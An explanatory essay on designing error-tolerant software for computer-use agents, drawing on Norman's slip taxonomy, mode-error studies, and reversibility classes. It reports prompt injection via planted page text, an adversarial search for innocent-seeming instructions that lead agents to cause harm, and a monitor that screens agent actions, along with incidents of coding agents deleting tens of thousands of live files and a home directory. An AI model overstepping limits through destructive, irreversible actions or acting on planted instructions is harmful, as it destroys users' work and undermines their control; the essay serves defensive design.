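# Error-tolerant interface design for computer-use agents

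## Error-tolerant interfaces and computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by operating ordinary software, including clicking, typing, opening files and running commands. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder that a small team shares. The agent sorts the invoices, renames a few scans and finds two documents with nearly the same name. It deletes the older one and reports that the folder is tidy. The deleted document was a colleague's draft, which she had left alone for three weeks because she was waiting for figures.

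How bad this is depends mostly on the software around the agent. If the folder has a trash that keeps deleted files for thirty days, and the colleague notices in time, she can restore the draft in seconds. If the agent used a command that bypasses the trash, she may never get it back. An error-tolerant interface (some designers say "forgiving") makes errors less likely, easy to notice and easy to reverse. Designers developed the idea for human users from the early 1980s onward. Some of their assumptions, such as that the user is watching the screen, no longer hold when the user is an agent.

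### How a computer-use agent works

An agent works in a loop. It observes the computer, chooses an action, carries it out and observes again. A compact notation for this comes from Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, published in March 2026. At time t the computer is in a state sₜ, which covers everything on the machine, including every running process. The agent receives only a partial view of that state, the observation oₜ, for example a screenshot of the application in the foreground. From the observation and the user's instruction i, the agent's policy π (its rule for choosing what to do) yields an action aₜ:

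aₜ ~ π( · | oₜ, i )

The tilde means that the agent draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same screen and instruction can lead to different actions on different runs. This formula is the simplest form, and most useful agents also need a memory of earlier observations. The loop ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reaches a step limit.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the same cycle. The system adds screenshots to the model's context, the model reasons in text about the next step, and then it clicks, scrolls or types until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs user input. Between reasoning and acting, there is often a step that researchers call grounding, in which the system converts the model's description of an action, such as "click the submit button", into screen coordinates. The description can be wrong, or the system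 can convert a correct description into the wrong coordinates.

The gap between the state and the observation causes much of the trouble in the shared folder. The agent's observation includes file names, dates and perhaps sizes, but not the colleague's plan to return to her draft, which may be in a chat thread the agent never opened. After the deletion, the next screenshot shows one file fewer, as it would after a successful cleanup. The loop therefore gives an agent repeated chances to notice its errors, but only those that are visible as errors in what it observes.

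Timing adds to the problem. Sager and colleagues found that research agents commonly take a screenshot only after their own actions, on the assumption that nothing else changes in the meantime. On a real desktop, emails arrive and coworkers edit files, so the screenshot can be out of date by the time the agent clicks.

### Acting through the screen or through commands

An agent can act through the graphical interface, as a person does, or it can issue commands to the operating system's command line or to an application programming interface (API), the set of operations that one program offers to others. Sager and colleagues make finer distinctions. Some agents send mouse and keyboard input to screen coordinates. Some address a button or field by its identifier in the page's code. Others use ready-made commands such as "send email", or write and run short programs.

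Working through the screen lets an agent use a wider range of software. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, described it as meant to navigate software much as a person does, so that developers need not build a separate API integration for each application. GitHub (2026) similarly explains that it added computer use to its Copilot assistant because a lot of older software has no API or command line.

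Whether an agent uses the graphical interface or commands affects error tolerance because most safeguards in desktop software are in the graphical interface, where designers expected a person to be. A file manager usually moves a deleted file to the trash, while the standard Unix command removes it outright and, by default, usually doesn't ask for confirmation. However, a command names its target exactly and normally returns an error message when it fails, whereas a click at the wrong coordinates activates whatever is there.

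Designers cannot assume that an agent will stick to one interface. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) surveys current benchmarks (standard test sets), including WeaveBench and Agents' Last Exam. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that combine screen, command-line, code and browser operations, and Agents' Last Exam has more than a thousand tasks in which agents use both windows and a terminal. An agent that deletes a file from the command line will not see a warning attached to the delete button.

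### What agents can do in late 2026, and who has them

The best agents now do very well on short tasks. OSWorld-Verified tests agents on desktop jobs that take a person about two minutes. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%. OpenAI's agent scored 38.1% on the original version of the test in January 2025.

Agents do less well on long tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount in messy receipts, react to an email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best agent in June 2026 completed 20.6% of the tasks. Steel.dev, which compiles public results, now lists higher scores of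 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, although Claude was tested on a version whose tasks and grading Anthropic had modified. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. It scores 5.2 points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

Those percentages count only tasks that an agent finishes in full. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that graders check each task against about 27 checkpoints on average and count it as complete only if every checkpoint passes. The average share of checkpoints passed is much higher, at 77.9% for Fable 5.1 on its modified version and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the subset of tasks that runs offline. The gap between the two kinds of score means that agents often do most of a task but leave something missing or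 wrong. For whoever has to clean up afterwards, a half-filed expense claim can be more awkward to deal with than one that nobody has started.

XLANG Lab also looked at why the agents failed. The agents dropped constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed where they could have asked, and skipped checking their work. Inaccurate clicking was not the main cause. The agents spent under 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors. These were mid-2026 models, and later ones may well check themselves more, but the findings are a reason not to leave error recovery to the agent alone.

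Harmful side effects have become rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on computer-use tasks that the company selected adversarially to provoke misbehavior. The failure rate was 22.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, or 1.8% with an automatic reviewer switched on. Ordinary office work is presumably less likely to provoke failures, so the everyday rate should be lower, but it is unlikely to be zero. Across a great many tasks, even a low rate means that agents will regularly do damage such as deleting drafts.

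Computer-use agents are already mainstream products. On November 19, 2026, Google gave its Gemini app for the Mac the ability to operate other applications. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) promotes the feature for everyday repetitive tasks. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it is open to paying subscribers in the United States and handles jobs involving dozens of actions. The article also names two rivals, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can keep working on a cloud machine while the user's computer is offline. GitHub's Copilot has offered computer use on macOS and Windows in public preview since October. It is harder to determine how many people use these agents than who has access to them.

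The agent in the Gemini release works in a background window so that the user can do something else. A preview pane shows each step, but a user busy in another window will probably not be watching it for errors.

### Where error-tolerant design comes from

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman began his 1983 paper with a puzzle: a few interactive systems aroused real enthusiasm in their users, while most met with grudging acceptance or hostility. The systems people liked, argued Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation*, let them operate on visible objects. Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman, in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, quote his three defining properties. The object of interest stays on display. Users act on it physically or press labeled buttons instead of typing commands in a special syntax. And operations are quick, small and reversible, with an effect that is visible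 at once. (The name is a little older than the famous paper. Nielsen (2023), in *Direct Manipulation*, dates it to 1983, but Hutchins, Hollan and Norman cite uses going back to 1974.)

Small, visible, reversible operations make an interface error-tolerant. A user who drags a file to the wrong place sees it land there and can drag it back. Pointing also prevents some errors altogether, because a user can't point at an object that doesn't exist. An agent that types commands loses this protection, since it can name a file that isn't there.

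In the same year, the cognitive scientist Norman published *Design rules based on analyses of human error*. He argued that many properties of existing systems encourage people to err, and that designers who study these errors can make them less frequent and less damaging. In a 1986 chapter, "Designing for Error", Clayton Lewis and Norman added that people will err whatever the designer does, so the system should also help them discover errors and recover from them. Lecture slides by Holleis (2009), in *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, summarize the advice as a checklist: assume that every possible error will happen, make errors less likely, detect them, limit their effects and make actions reversible.

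By the 1990s this was standard guidance. Evaluators still use Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics to inspect interfaces. One of them is error prevention, which Insight Chaos' *Preventing User Errors* (2015) ranks among the most important. Two others are that users should have an easy way out of unwanted states, including undo, and that error messages should help people diagnose and fix the problem.

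An interface can be easy to use without being error-tolerant. A course reading from MIT's *User Interface Design & Implementation* describes a scheduling site that people learned in moments by dragging across blocks of time. Half of one group marked their busy hours instead of their free ones, and the whole group had to start again.

In the shared folder example, each of the three aims of error-tolerant design would need a separate feature. To prevent the error, the storage service could refuse to let an agent delete files that somebody else wrote. To make it noticeable, the service could tell the colleague that her draft has been deleted. To make it reversible, the service could keep the deleted file for a month. Keeping the file protects the draft during that month whatever the reason for the deletion, while prevention only works on errors that somebody foresaw, and agents are too new for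 anyone to have a full list.

### Slips, mistakes and ways back

Norman also distinguishes two basic kinds of error. In a *slip*, the intention is right but the action differs from it, as when an agent plans to delete a duplicate invoice and clicks the row below it. In a *mistake*, the action is carried out as intended but the intention or plan is wrong, as when an agent wrongly concludes that a draft is an abandoned copy and deletes it. In 2025, OpenAI used "model mistakes" more loosely, for any harmful action that the user did not intend, from a typo in an email to the permanent deletion of an important document. Norman's narrower sense is more useful to a designer because slips and mistakes need different remedies. For example, larger buttons spaced further apart may prevent a misclick but won't correct a bad plan.

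*Undo* restores the state before an action, which gets harder once other people have changed the same file. Some actions can't be undone because they have an *external effect*, a consequence beyond what the system can restore. For example, once a client has read an agent's email saying that the draft is cancelled, no software can reverse that. The remaining option is *compensation*, a further action that offsets the effect without erasing it, such as a correction email or a refund.

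A *confirmation* is a request that a person approve an action before it runs. Current products differ in what users must approve. Google says that Gemini users "approve key actions before they happen". GitHub's Copilot requests approval before it takes control of an application, and users can choose to always allow a given application. Approving a file manager this way, for example, lets the agent operate it without specifying which files the agent may delete.

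### Platforms, app developers and agent builders

Three parties could have saved the colleague's draft. *Platforms* are the operating systems, browsers and cloud services on which everything else runs. *App developers* make the programs that the agent operates. *Agent builders* make the agent and decide what it may do without asking. GitHub's demonstration of its agent, Copilot, working through an expense report in Safari involves all three. Apple supplies the browser and the operating system, macOS, which requires the user to grant permissions for accessibility control and screen recording before Copilot can do anything. Someone else may well have written the expense system, perhaps long before such agents existed.

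One company can hold several of these roles. Google builds Gemini, makes the Chrome browser and runs a large cloud storage service, but its agent depends on Apple's operating system when it runs on a Mac.

The parties also have different information. The agent builder has the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning, so it is well placed to notice that "tidy" might not mean "delete". An app developer knows what the objects in its program are, such as a draft last edited by a colleague. A platform typically has neither kind of information, but it can keep a copy of a deleted file whether the agent clicked a button or typed a command.

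## Identify the slips and mode errors to design against

To prevent errors, a designer needs a list of the likely ones. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) provides a good list for human users. It sorts by cause about a thousand incidents, including kitchen accidents, misspoken words and pilot errors. Many of the causes lie in human memory and habit, which agents don't share. Agents still make some of the same errors for different reasons, so a designer has to check whether each remedy depends on the human cause.

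### How people slip

Norman explains slips with a model of how people carry out practiced actions. An intention, such as driving home, activates a set of smaller routines for steering, braking and turning. Each routine runs by itself once the situation resembles its trigger closely enough, which leaves the driver free to talk or listen to the radio. But a driver who plans to stop at the fish store, just off the usual route, has to keep the extra turn active in memory until the right corner. If that memory fades, the usual routine takes over and the driver goes straight home.

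Some slips happen because someone misjudges the situation. Norman calls these *mode errors*, after text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user correctly typed the word "edit" without realizing the editor was in command mode, which deleted the whole manuscript and then removed the ability to undo the deletion.

In a *description error*, a person specifies an action too loosely and performs it on a similar but wrong object. Norman's examples include putting a sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with the same size opening, and throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in another room.

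A *capture error* happens when an action resembles a more familiar one and the person does the familiar one instead. Someone who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copier and went from ten to jack, queen and king. The psychologist James Reason, whose collections of slips Norman used, thought that the more often and the more recently a person had used a routine, the more likely it was to intrude.

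Something in a person's surroundings can also trigger the wrong action, which Norman calls a data-driven slip. A man standing outside a room meant to phone the department secretary and tell her the room number, but he dialed the room number instead. People also forget their intentions partway through an action. They stand in front of an open refrigerator wondering why they came, or pour a second kettle of water into a teapot they have just filled. Sometimes people think of an action and then proceed as if they had done it. One computer user thought of the character that would erase a faulty line, never typed it, and carried on as if the line were gone.

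These categories overlap. Norman classifies answering the phone by bellowing "Come in" as a mode error, but adds that it could equally be a capture error. He leaves out errors in choosing goals and making decisions, which he calls mistakes.

Two years later, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman matched remedies to causes. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists them. Mode errors call for better feedback about the system's state. Description errors call for a better arrangement of the system's parts, described in course slides from Georgia Tech (2007) as making objects easy to tell apart. To prevent capture errors, designers should avoid overlapping command sequences. Reminders help when people forget what they intended to do. Norman also warned that inconsistency leads to errors.

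### Modes, and a pedal that prevents mode errors

Jef Raskin gave a stricter definition of a mode in *The Humane Interface* (2000). An interface is modal with respect to a gesture, such as a keypress, when its response to that gesture depends on its current state and the state is not at the user's locus of attention. By this definition, a user who has just pressed Caps Lock to type a heading isn't in a mode, because she is attending to the capitals, but she is in one ten minutes later if she has forgotten about the key. Raskin had no objection to the Shift key, which changes the meaning of other keys only while the user holds it down. He called this a quasimode.

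In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) doubted that designers could abolish modes altogether, as some wanted to. Even on the supposedly modeless Macintosh, typing could rename a file if one was selected but usually did little otherwise. They therefore tested which kind of feedback best keeps people aware of the mode.

The experiment used a simplified version of vi, a Unix editor known for mode errors. The keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in one mode and type letters in the other. Twelve expert vi users and twelve novices worked through a text of about 190 words, 75 of them in capitals, and inserted the string "errorerror" after each capitalized word. About every 4.5 seconds, a second computer beeped until the participant found and clicked a number on its screen.

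Each person did the task in four conditions. They switched modes either with the keyboard or by holding down a piano pedal while they inserted text, and the screen either turned dark pink during insertion or stayed white. Both the pedal and the color significantly reduced mode errors. The pedal accounted for 11.0% to 15.6% of the variance in errors and the color for 4.1% to 4.8%, depending on whether an unnecessary press of Escape counted as an error. The pedal also helped people resume editing faster after an interruption, but the color did not. For experts who had the pedal, the color was redundant.

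A second experiment tested whether using the foot or holding the pedal down made the difference. Fifteen experts tried the keyboard, the original pedal, which they had to hold down, and a latching pedal, which they pressed once to enter insert mode and again to leave it. On the stricter count of errors, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard, and the original pedal was better than both. Sellen and colleagues concluded that people make fewer mode errors when they actively maintain the mode. The groups were small and did an artificial task under constant interruption, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an ordinary office. The comparison between the two pedals is still convincing because both used the foot.

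When the experts were unsure of the mode, they pressed Escape, a habit that is also useful for agents. In vi, Escape always leads to command mode, and if the editor is already there, it just beeps. The experts couldn't do this with the latching pedal, because an extra press would have switched the mode.

### Mode errors in agents

Raskin's definition relies on attention, so it needs some translation before it applies to an agent. In the notation of the agent loop, where o is the agent's partial observation of the state s, an action a is modal for the agent if two states look the same to it and a has importantly different effects in them:

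o(s) = o(s′), but effect(s, a) ≠ effect(s′, a)

Here o should include whatever the agent remembers from earlier steps. The condition covers states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent can also overlook a state that is visible in its screenshot, as a typist overlooks the Caps Lock light. The remedy in that case is to make the state harder to ignore.

The working directory, the folder in which a command line currently operates, is a mode of this kind. The Georgia Tech slides give the human example of deleting a file while in the wrong directory. *Building Effective Agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, Anthropic, 2024) describes a coding agent that made errors with relative file paths, which start from the working directory, after it had moved out of the project's main folder. Schluntz and Zhang changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which give the full location from the top of the disk,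 and the model then used it flawlessly.

That is an anecdote about one tool, but it fits what Sellen and colleagues found. A pedal works through the body, so it can't help an agent directly. An absolute path has a similar effect because the agent restates the location in every command and doesn't have to keep track of the current directory. Like the experts who pressed Escape out of habit, an agent that isn't sure where it is can set the directory again without harm. For the same reason, a command such as "turn sharing off" is safer for an agent than "toggle sharing", which does the opposite of what the agent wants if it is wrong about the current setting.

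Other mode errors come from timing. When a dialog box appears while someone is typing, their next keystroke can answer it before their attention catches up with the screen. An agent needs time to compute its next action, so it may click based on a screenshot that no longer matches the desktop. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a step took 28.1 seconds on average, including 7.2 seconds for an added safety check. Current agents may well be faster, but any check that runs between the screenshot and the click makes the screenshot older.

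An agent can also mistake a live system for a test copy. People usually make the two look alike because tests on a copy that differs much from the original are of little use. A command that is harmless in the test copy can be ruinous in the live system.

### Wrong objects, strong habits and lost instructions

Description errors have nearly the same cause in humans and agents. Norman attributes these slips to an ambiguous or incomplete specification, and a request such as "clean up this folder" gives an agent that kind of specification. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for harmless-sounding instructions that lead agents to do damage. They started from 66 ordinary tasks in the OSWorld test set. Language models proposed small wording changes, and the agent carried out the reworded task. If it did no harm, the system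 revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times. Other models checked that each version still read like a realistic and innocent request.

With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, the search produced harm from 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that spanned several applications. All the starting points came from tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs with the original wording. The stronger Claude 4.5 Opus did no better, at 85.0% and 86.7% on a smaller sample. An automatic judge decided what counted as harm, and three researchers who reviewed a selection of the flagged runs confirmed 79.5% of them.

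These rates don't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because the search kept going until it found a wording that led to a failure. The patterns behind the rates are more useful to a designer. When asked vaguely to clean up, agents deleted too much. In another case, a user wanted an account with limited rights, and the agent enabled password logins for the whole machine. When users did not state limits, agents did not reliably default to cautious choices, such as preserving data.

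In a log, an overbroad cleanup looks the same as a description error, since in both the agent performed a suitable action on the wrong objects. But Jones and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent worked toward the harmful outcome. They excluded slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save, which they expect better models to make less often. Most of what they found would be mistakes in Norman's terms, which clearer labels or icons won't prevent. An agent that has decided that "clean up" includes a colleague's draft needs a limit on what it may delete, or a user who says what to keep.

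The resemblance is looser for capture errors, because an agent has no muscle memory. But its model learned from text in which some sequences are far more common than others, so an agent told to save a report in an unusual folder might sometimes save it in the usual one. Comparing common and rare versions of the same task would test this conjecture. If it holds, Norman's remedy of not giving a dangerous command the same opening steps as a routine one should also work for agents.

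Data-driven slips have a counterpart in agents, with serious consequences. In the Stroop effect, people trying to name the ink color of a printed word find it very hard to ignore the word itself. An agent reading a web page can similarly start acting on text in the page instead of on the user's request. The cause is different, because the user's instruction and the page's contents both reach the model as input, and nothing in that input forces the model to treat the page only as information. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in the page, which is called prompt injection.

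Ning and colleagues built a test set of 2,264 agent steps, which people labeled by whether each step served the user's intent. In 562 steps the agent was following planted instructions, in 210 it did harm without any attack, and in 228 it did something harmless but irrelevant to the task. These proportions do not show how common each type is in practice, because the planted instructions came from benchmarks designed around attacks, and the researchers also inserted errors into normal runs when spontaneous ones proved too rare to collect in quantity. For each inserted error, a language model picked an unintended subgoal and the step at which the agent would turn to it, and people checked the results.

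Agents also lose intentions, as people do. When XLANG Lab examined failures on OSWorld 2.0, it found agents that dropped constraints the user had stated. People forget an intention when its activation fades, while an agent may still have the constraint in its context, hundreds of steps back, but give it too little weight. In both cases, it helps to put the constraint where the action happens. If a user says that nothing in the folder "Contracts" may change, a write lock on the folder is more dependable than the sentence in the original request.

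### Noticing a slip before it takes effect

People catch many of their slips while making them. Norman thought this requires a monitoring mechanism, separate from the one that selects actions, which compares what the person intended with what is happening. He added that the comparison is difficult because an intention, such as making tea, is specified at a very different level from the hand movements that carry it out.

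Ning and colleagues built a similar program for agents, DeAction, which inspects each proposed action before it runs. A quick check approves steps that obviously serve the task, such as opening the mail program when the user wants to send an email. Anything less clear goes to a slower analysis, which looks for planted instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the request. If DeAction rejects an action, it gives the agent the reason so the agent can propose another.

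In live trials, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agents corrected 78% of those. Three agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with it as without. DeAction sometimes misjudged actions that consisted only of screen coordinates, which supports Norman's point about levels, since "Click at 412, 688" is hard to compare with "keep the invoices". It was also weaker on errors that arose within the agent than on planted instructions, which tend to leave visible clues.

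On the test set, the best version of DeAction caught 76.8% of the bad steps, and 89.9% of its alarms were right. The share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary work, where bad steps are less common. Nearly half the steps in the test set were bad, and based on these figures, DeAction raised a false alarm on about 7% of the good ones. If only one step in fifty were bad and DeAction's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in five would be right. A false alarm does little harm when the agent only has to reconsider, but it would be a nuisance if each one interrupted a person.

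### The deletion of 48,218 files

In September 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted most of his project. The post has since disappeared, and the story depends on his account. Fadilpašić (2026) reported it in English for TechRadar in *'I broke something'*, and InternetUA (2026) relayed the details in Ukrainian in *«Я щось зламав»*.

The developer was working on software that analyzes historical data on stock options. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct the copies, test the result and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven recovery tasks went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the test copy, or mirror, which contained 614 links that looked like Windows folders but led to the developer's working files elsewhere on the disk.

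According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, the agent wrote a script to clear the mirror, but the script failed to recognize the links. It followed them and deleted the files they pointed to. In 103 seconds, it deleted roughly 55,550 files. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 belonged to the working project.

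The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their stored contents and history were gone. Afterwards the agent told Craig that it had broken something.

In Norman's scheme this is probably a mode error. The deletion was right for ordinary folders, but these folders were not in the state the agent had assumed. One could also call it a mistake, because the agent wrote the false assumption into its script before deleting anything. Either way, the script named a location in the test copy but deleted live files. Jones and colleagues would have excluded this case from their study because the agent did not set out to do something its user would have forbidden. They may be right that such errors will become rarer as models improve, but a leading coding agent made this one in the autumn of 2026.

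Most of the Reddit commenters blamed the developer and told him to use version control and regularly send copies to a remote service such as GitHub. It was sound advice, and a remote copy would have saved most of the work. But he had given an explicit instruction to leave the originals alone, and nothing on his computer enforced it.

Two other incidents involve home directories, the folders that hold a user's personal files. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. This looks like a description error, though the agent's explanation was "Sorry, typo". In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the deletion was caused by a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same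 name for different things.

### Speed, repetition and carrying on after an error

A person with a careless script can also delete 48,000 files in two minutes, but most people seldom write such scripts, while coding agents write and run them all day. Speed also removes the chance to catch a slip while it is happening. Someone who drags the wrong folders to the trash one by one may notice after the third, whereas Claude Code reported its error after the files were gone.

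Agents' errors can also repeat across users. A slip such as dialing a room number usually affects one person once, but thousands of people may use copies of the same agent, and wording that misleads one copy may mislead the others. It can even mislead agents from other companies. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that had led Claude 4.5 Haiku or Opus to do harm and tested each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once. If an ambiguous button misleads one agent, the app's developer therefore has good reason to fix it for all of them.

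A long run of successes can also mislead someone watching the agent. The ten tasks that went well before the deletion would have given them good reason to relax, but those tasks were weak evidence about the eleventh, the only one that required rebuilding the mirror.

Agents may also carry on after an error and make it worse. In the profile directory case, Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wiped everything to undo an error. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) provides older evidence on a smaller scale, from a language model editing code. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after a single failed edit. Part of the drop must reflect harder files, on which any editor would fail more often. But a failed attempt also leaves the agent with a confusing history and possibly a damaged file.

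A tool can interrupt this pattern by stopping after an unexpected result and requiring the agent to check the system again before the next change. If a script was supposed to delete 7,300 files and has deleted 8,000, something is wrong, whatever the reason.

### Designs that prevent the errors

Norman's first lesson for designers is to provide feedback that lets users tell what state the system is in, preferably without ambiguity. A red banner across the live system may be enough for a person, but an agent working from the command line never sees it. The reply to each command should therefore include the same information in words, such as which system the command ran on, in which folder and how many objects it affected.

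Sellen and colleagues distinguish feedback that people get only after acting from feedback they can use beforehand. In an earlier experiment, Monk cut mode errors by a third by playing a different keystroke sound in each mode. A typist who hears the wrong sound after one letter has only that letter to remove, but a sound that came after a bulk deletion would be useless. Before a command with large effects runs, it should show what it will affect and on which system.

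*Distinct names* for live and test systems are a simple precaution. The payments company Stripe begins its secret access keys with "sk_live_" or "sk_test_", so that a person or an agent can tell from the key itself whether real money is involved. The label should be part of the name and not just a color on the screen, because the name also appears in scripts, logs and commands. Naming was not enough for the folder links, which were all inside the mirror but led to files outside it. A deletion tool should therefore work out the real location of each path and judge the command by that.

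A *typed identifier* is a label that includes the kind of object it refers to. If a document service labels the colleague's draft "draft-4821" and an invoice "invoice-4821", a command for deleting invoices can refuse the draft, even if the agent has copied the wrong line from a list. Screen coordinates don't allow this check, because any point on the screen is a valid place to click. If the identifier also includes a version number, the service can reject a command based on an outdated screenshot or other observation, whatever caused the delay. For example, an agent that tries to delete version 7 of the draft after the colleague has saved version 8 gets an error and has to look again.

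The same idea can deal with ambiguous descriptions. A file-editing tool that Anthropic built for its coding agents in 2024 requires the model to supply the exact passage to replace and the new text. If the old passage occurs twice in the file, or not at all, the tool changes nothing and reports the problem. Norman traced description errors to specifications that fit more than one object, which the tool rejects.

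*SWE-agent* compared agents with and without a constraint of this sort. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, a command that replaced a range of lines in a file. A linter then checked the result for syntax errors. If the edit had broken the syntax, the tool discarded it and showed the agent the error message, the original passage and the failed version. On 300 software problems from real projects, the agent solved 18.0% with the check and 15.0% without it. With no special editing command, only the ordinary command line, it solved 10.3%.

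The check itself therefore added three percentage points, or nine problems out of 300, which could partly be luck. The evidence that a purpose-built editor helps is stronger. Models have since improved enough to do without either. In 2025 the same research group released mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line and solved about 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a different selection from the same source. So the 2024 result is no longer a reason to expect a syntax check to make an agent much more capable. The check still keeps code with syntax errors out of the file, which is useful when other people depend on that file.

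Well-formed actions can do a lot of harm. The deletion script ran without trouble, and the command that opened a machine to password logins was presumably valid too. To stop errors like these, a constraint has to cover an action's scope as well as its form. In the September case, a rule against deleting anything whose real location is outside the mirror would have been enough, and so would a rule to stop if the count went far beyond 7,300. But an agent that writes its own scripts can leave both rules out, so they offer more protection when the operating system enforces them, for example by denying the agent permission to change the live files.

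## Classify each action by how far it can be undone

A permission determines whether an agent may do something, but not whether the result can be repaired. An agent can have the same permission to delete files in a shared folder whether the folder keeps deleted files for thirty days or not at all. Removing every permission that could lead to damage would leave the agent with little to do, so a designer also needs to label each action with a *reversibility class*, which states whether, how and by whom its effects can be undone.

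An operation's name is a poor basis for labeling how far it can be undone. Cancelling an order is simple before the parcel ships, but afterwards it means sending the goods back. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found that closing a browser tab may lose a half-written text or nothing at all, depending on the browser and on how the page stores drafts. They also came across a tool called browser_find, which sounds read-only but has an option to write its results to a file. The AI system that helped them with the labeling missed this option and rated the tool harmless.

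### Five levels and three conditions

In a November 2026 paper, Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes for the tools that agents call. A tool here is an operation a program offers to an agent, such as "delete file" or "send email".

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
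| R1 | Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorization |

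R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords, service availability and physical objects. R4 covers disclosed information and destroyed data that has no copy.

R1 is the most demanding class because exact restoration has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An audit log might contain a document's old text and so meet the first condition, but the agent may still lack permission to restore the text, and an outside reader may already have seen the new version.

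A call takes the class of its worst effect. Each tool has a base class set by the broadest thing it can do, and rules can lower the class for narrower uses that they positively identify. The absence of an alarming keyword isn't enough to lower it, because a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads but can call functions that do more. Unclassified tools count as R4. An organization can lower a class for its own setup if it documents why, but it can't lower the class of an action that still discloses information.

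All of this assumes that the call does what the agent requested. In the September deletion, clearing the test copy could have been labeled R1 because the developer still had the originals to copy from. But the script deleted the originals too, so the label would not have helped.

### Six operations in an email and calendar app

The table shows how the rules classify some operations in an ordinary email and calendar app. In each row, changing one detail moves the operation to another class.

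| Operation | Class | Changed detail | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | R0 | The results overwrite an existing file that has no copy | R4 |
| Rewrite a private draft in an app that keeps no old versions | R4 | The agent first saves a copy and confirms that it exists | R1 |
| Delete an entry from the user's own calendar, which has a trash | R1 | The entry belongs to a colleague, and only she can restore it | R3 |
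| Invite two colleagues to a meeting | R2 | The invitation also sends a client the confidential agenda | R4 |
| Let an assistant edit the calendar | R3 | The new setting publishes the calendar on the web | R4 |
| Send an email to a client | R4 | The only recipient is the user | R1 |

The saved copy makes the change to the draft reversible because the draft is private. A copy of the email to the client wouldn't help, since the client has already read it. The copy also has to exist before the agent starts writing. If saving it fails, Waghmare and Sufi's rules put the action back in its old class. Copies also expire, so the deleted calendar entry stays in R1 only while it is in the trash.

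Shared ownership affects the second condition because an agent may have permission to remove a colleague's entry from a team calendar but not to restore it. Recovery then depends on the colleague being available and willing to restore it.

The invitation is the most debatable row. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, but when a notification merely accompanies another change, they class the action by that change. An invitation is a bit of both, and they concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance. Even the R2 label is somewhat optimistic, because a colleague may have bought a train ticket by the time the agent cancels the meeting. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) call it a phantom compensation when an agent withdraws its own action but somebody else's reaction to it remains. Their example is a supplier who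 starts work on an offer that is later retracted.

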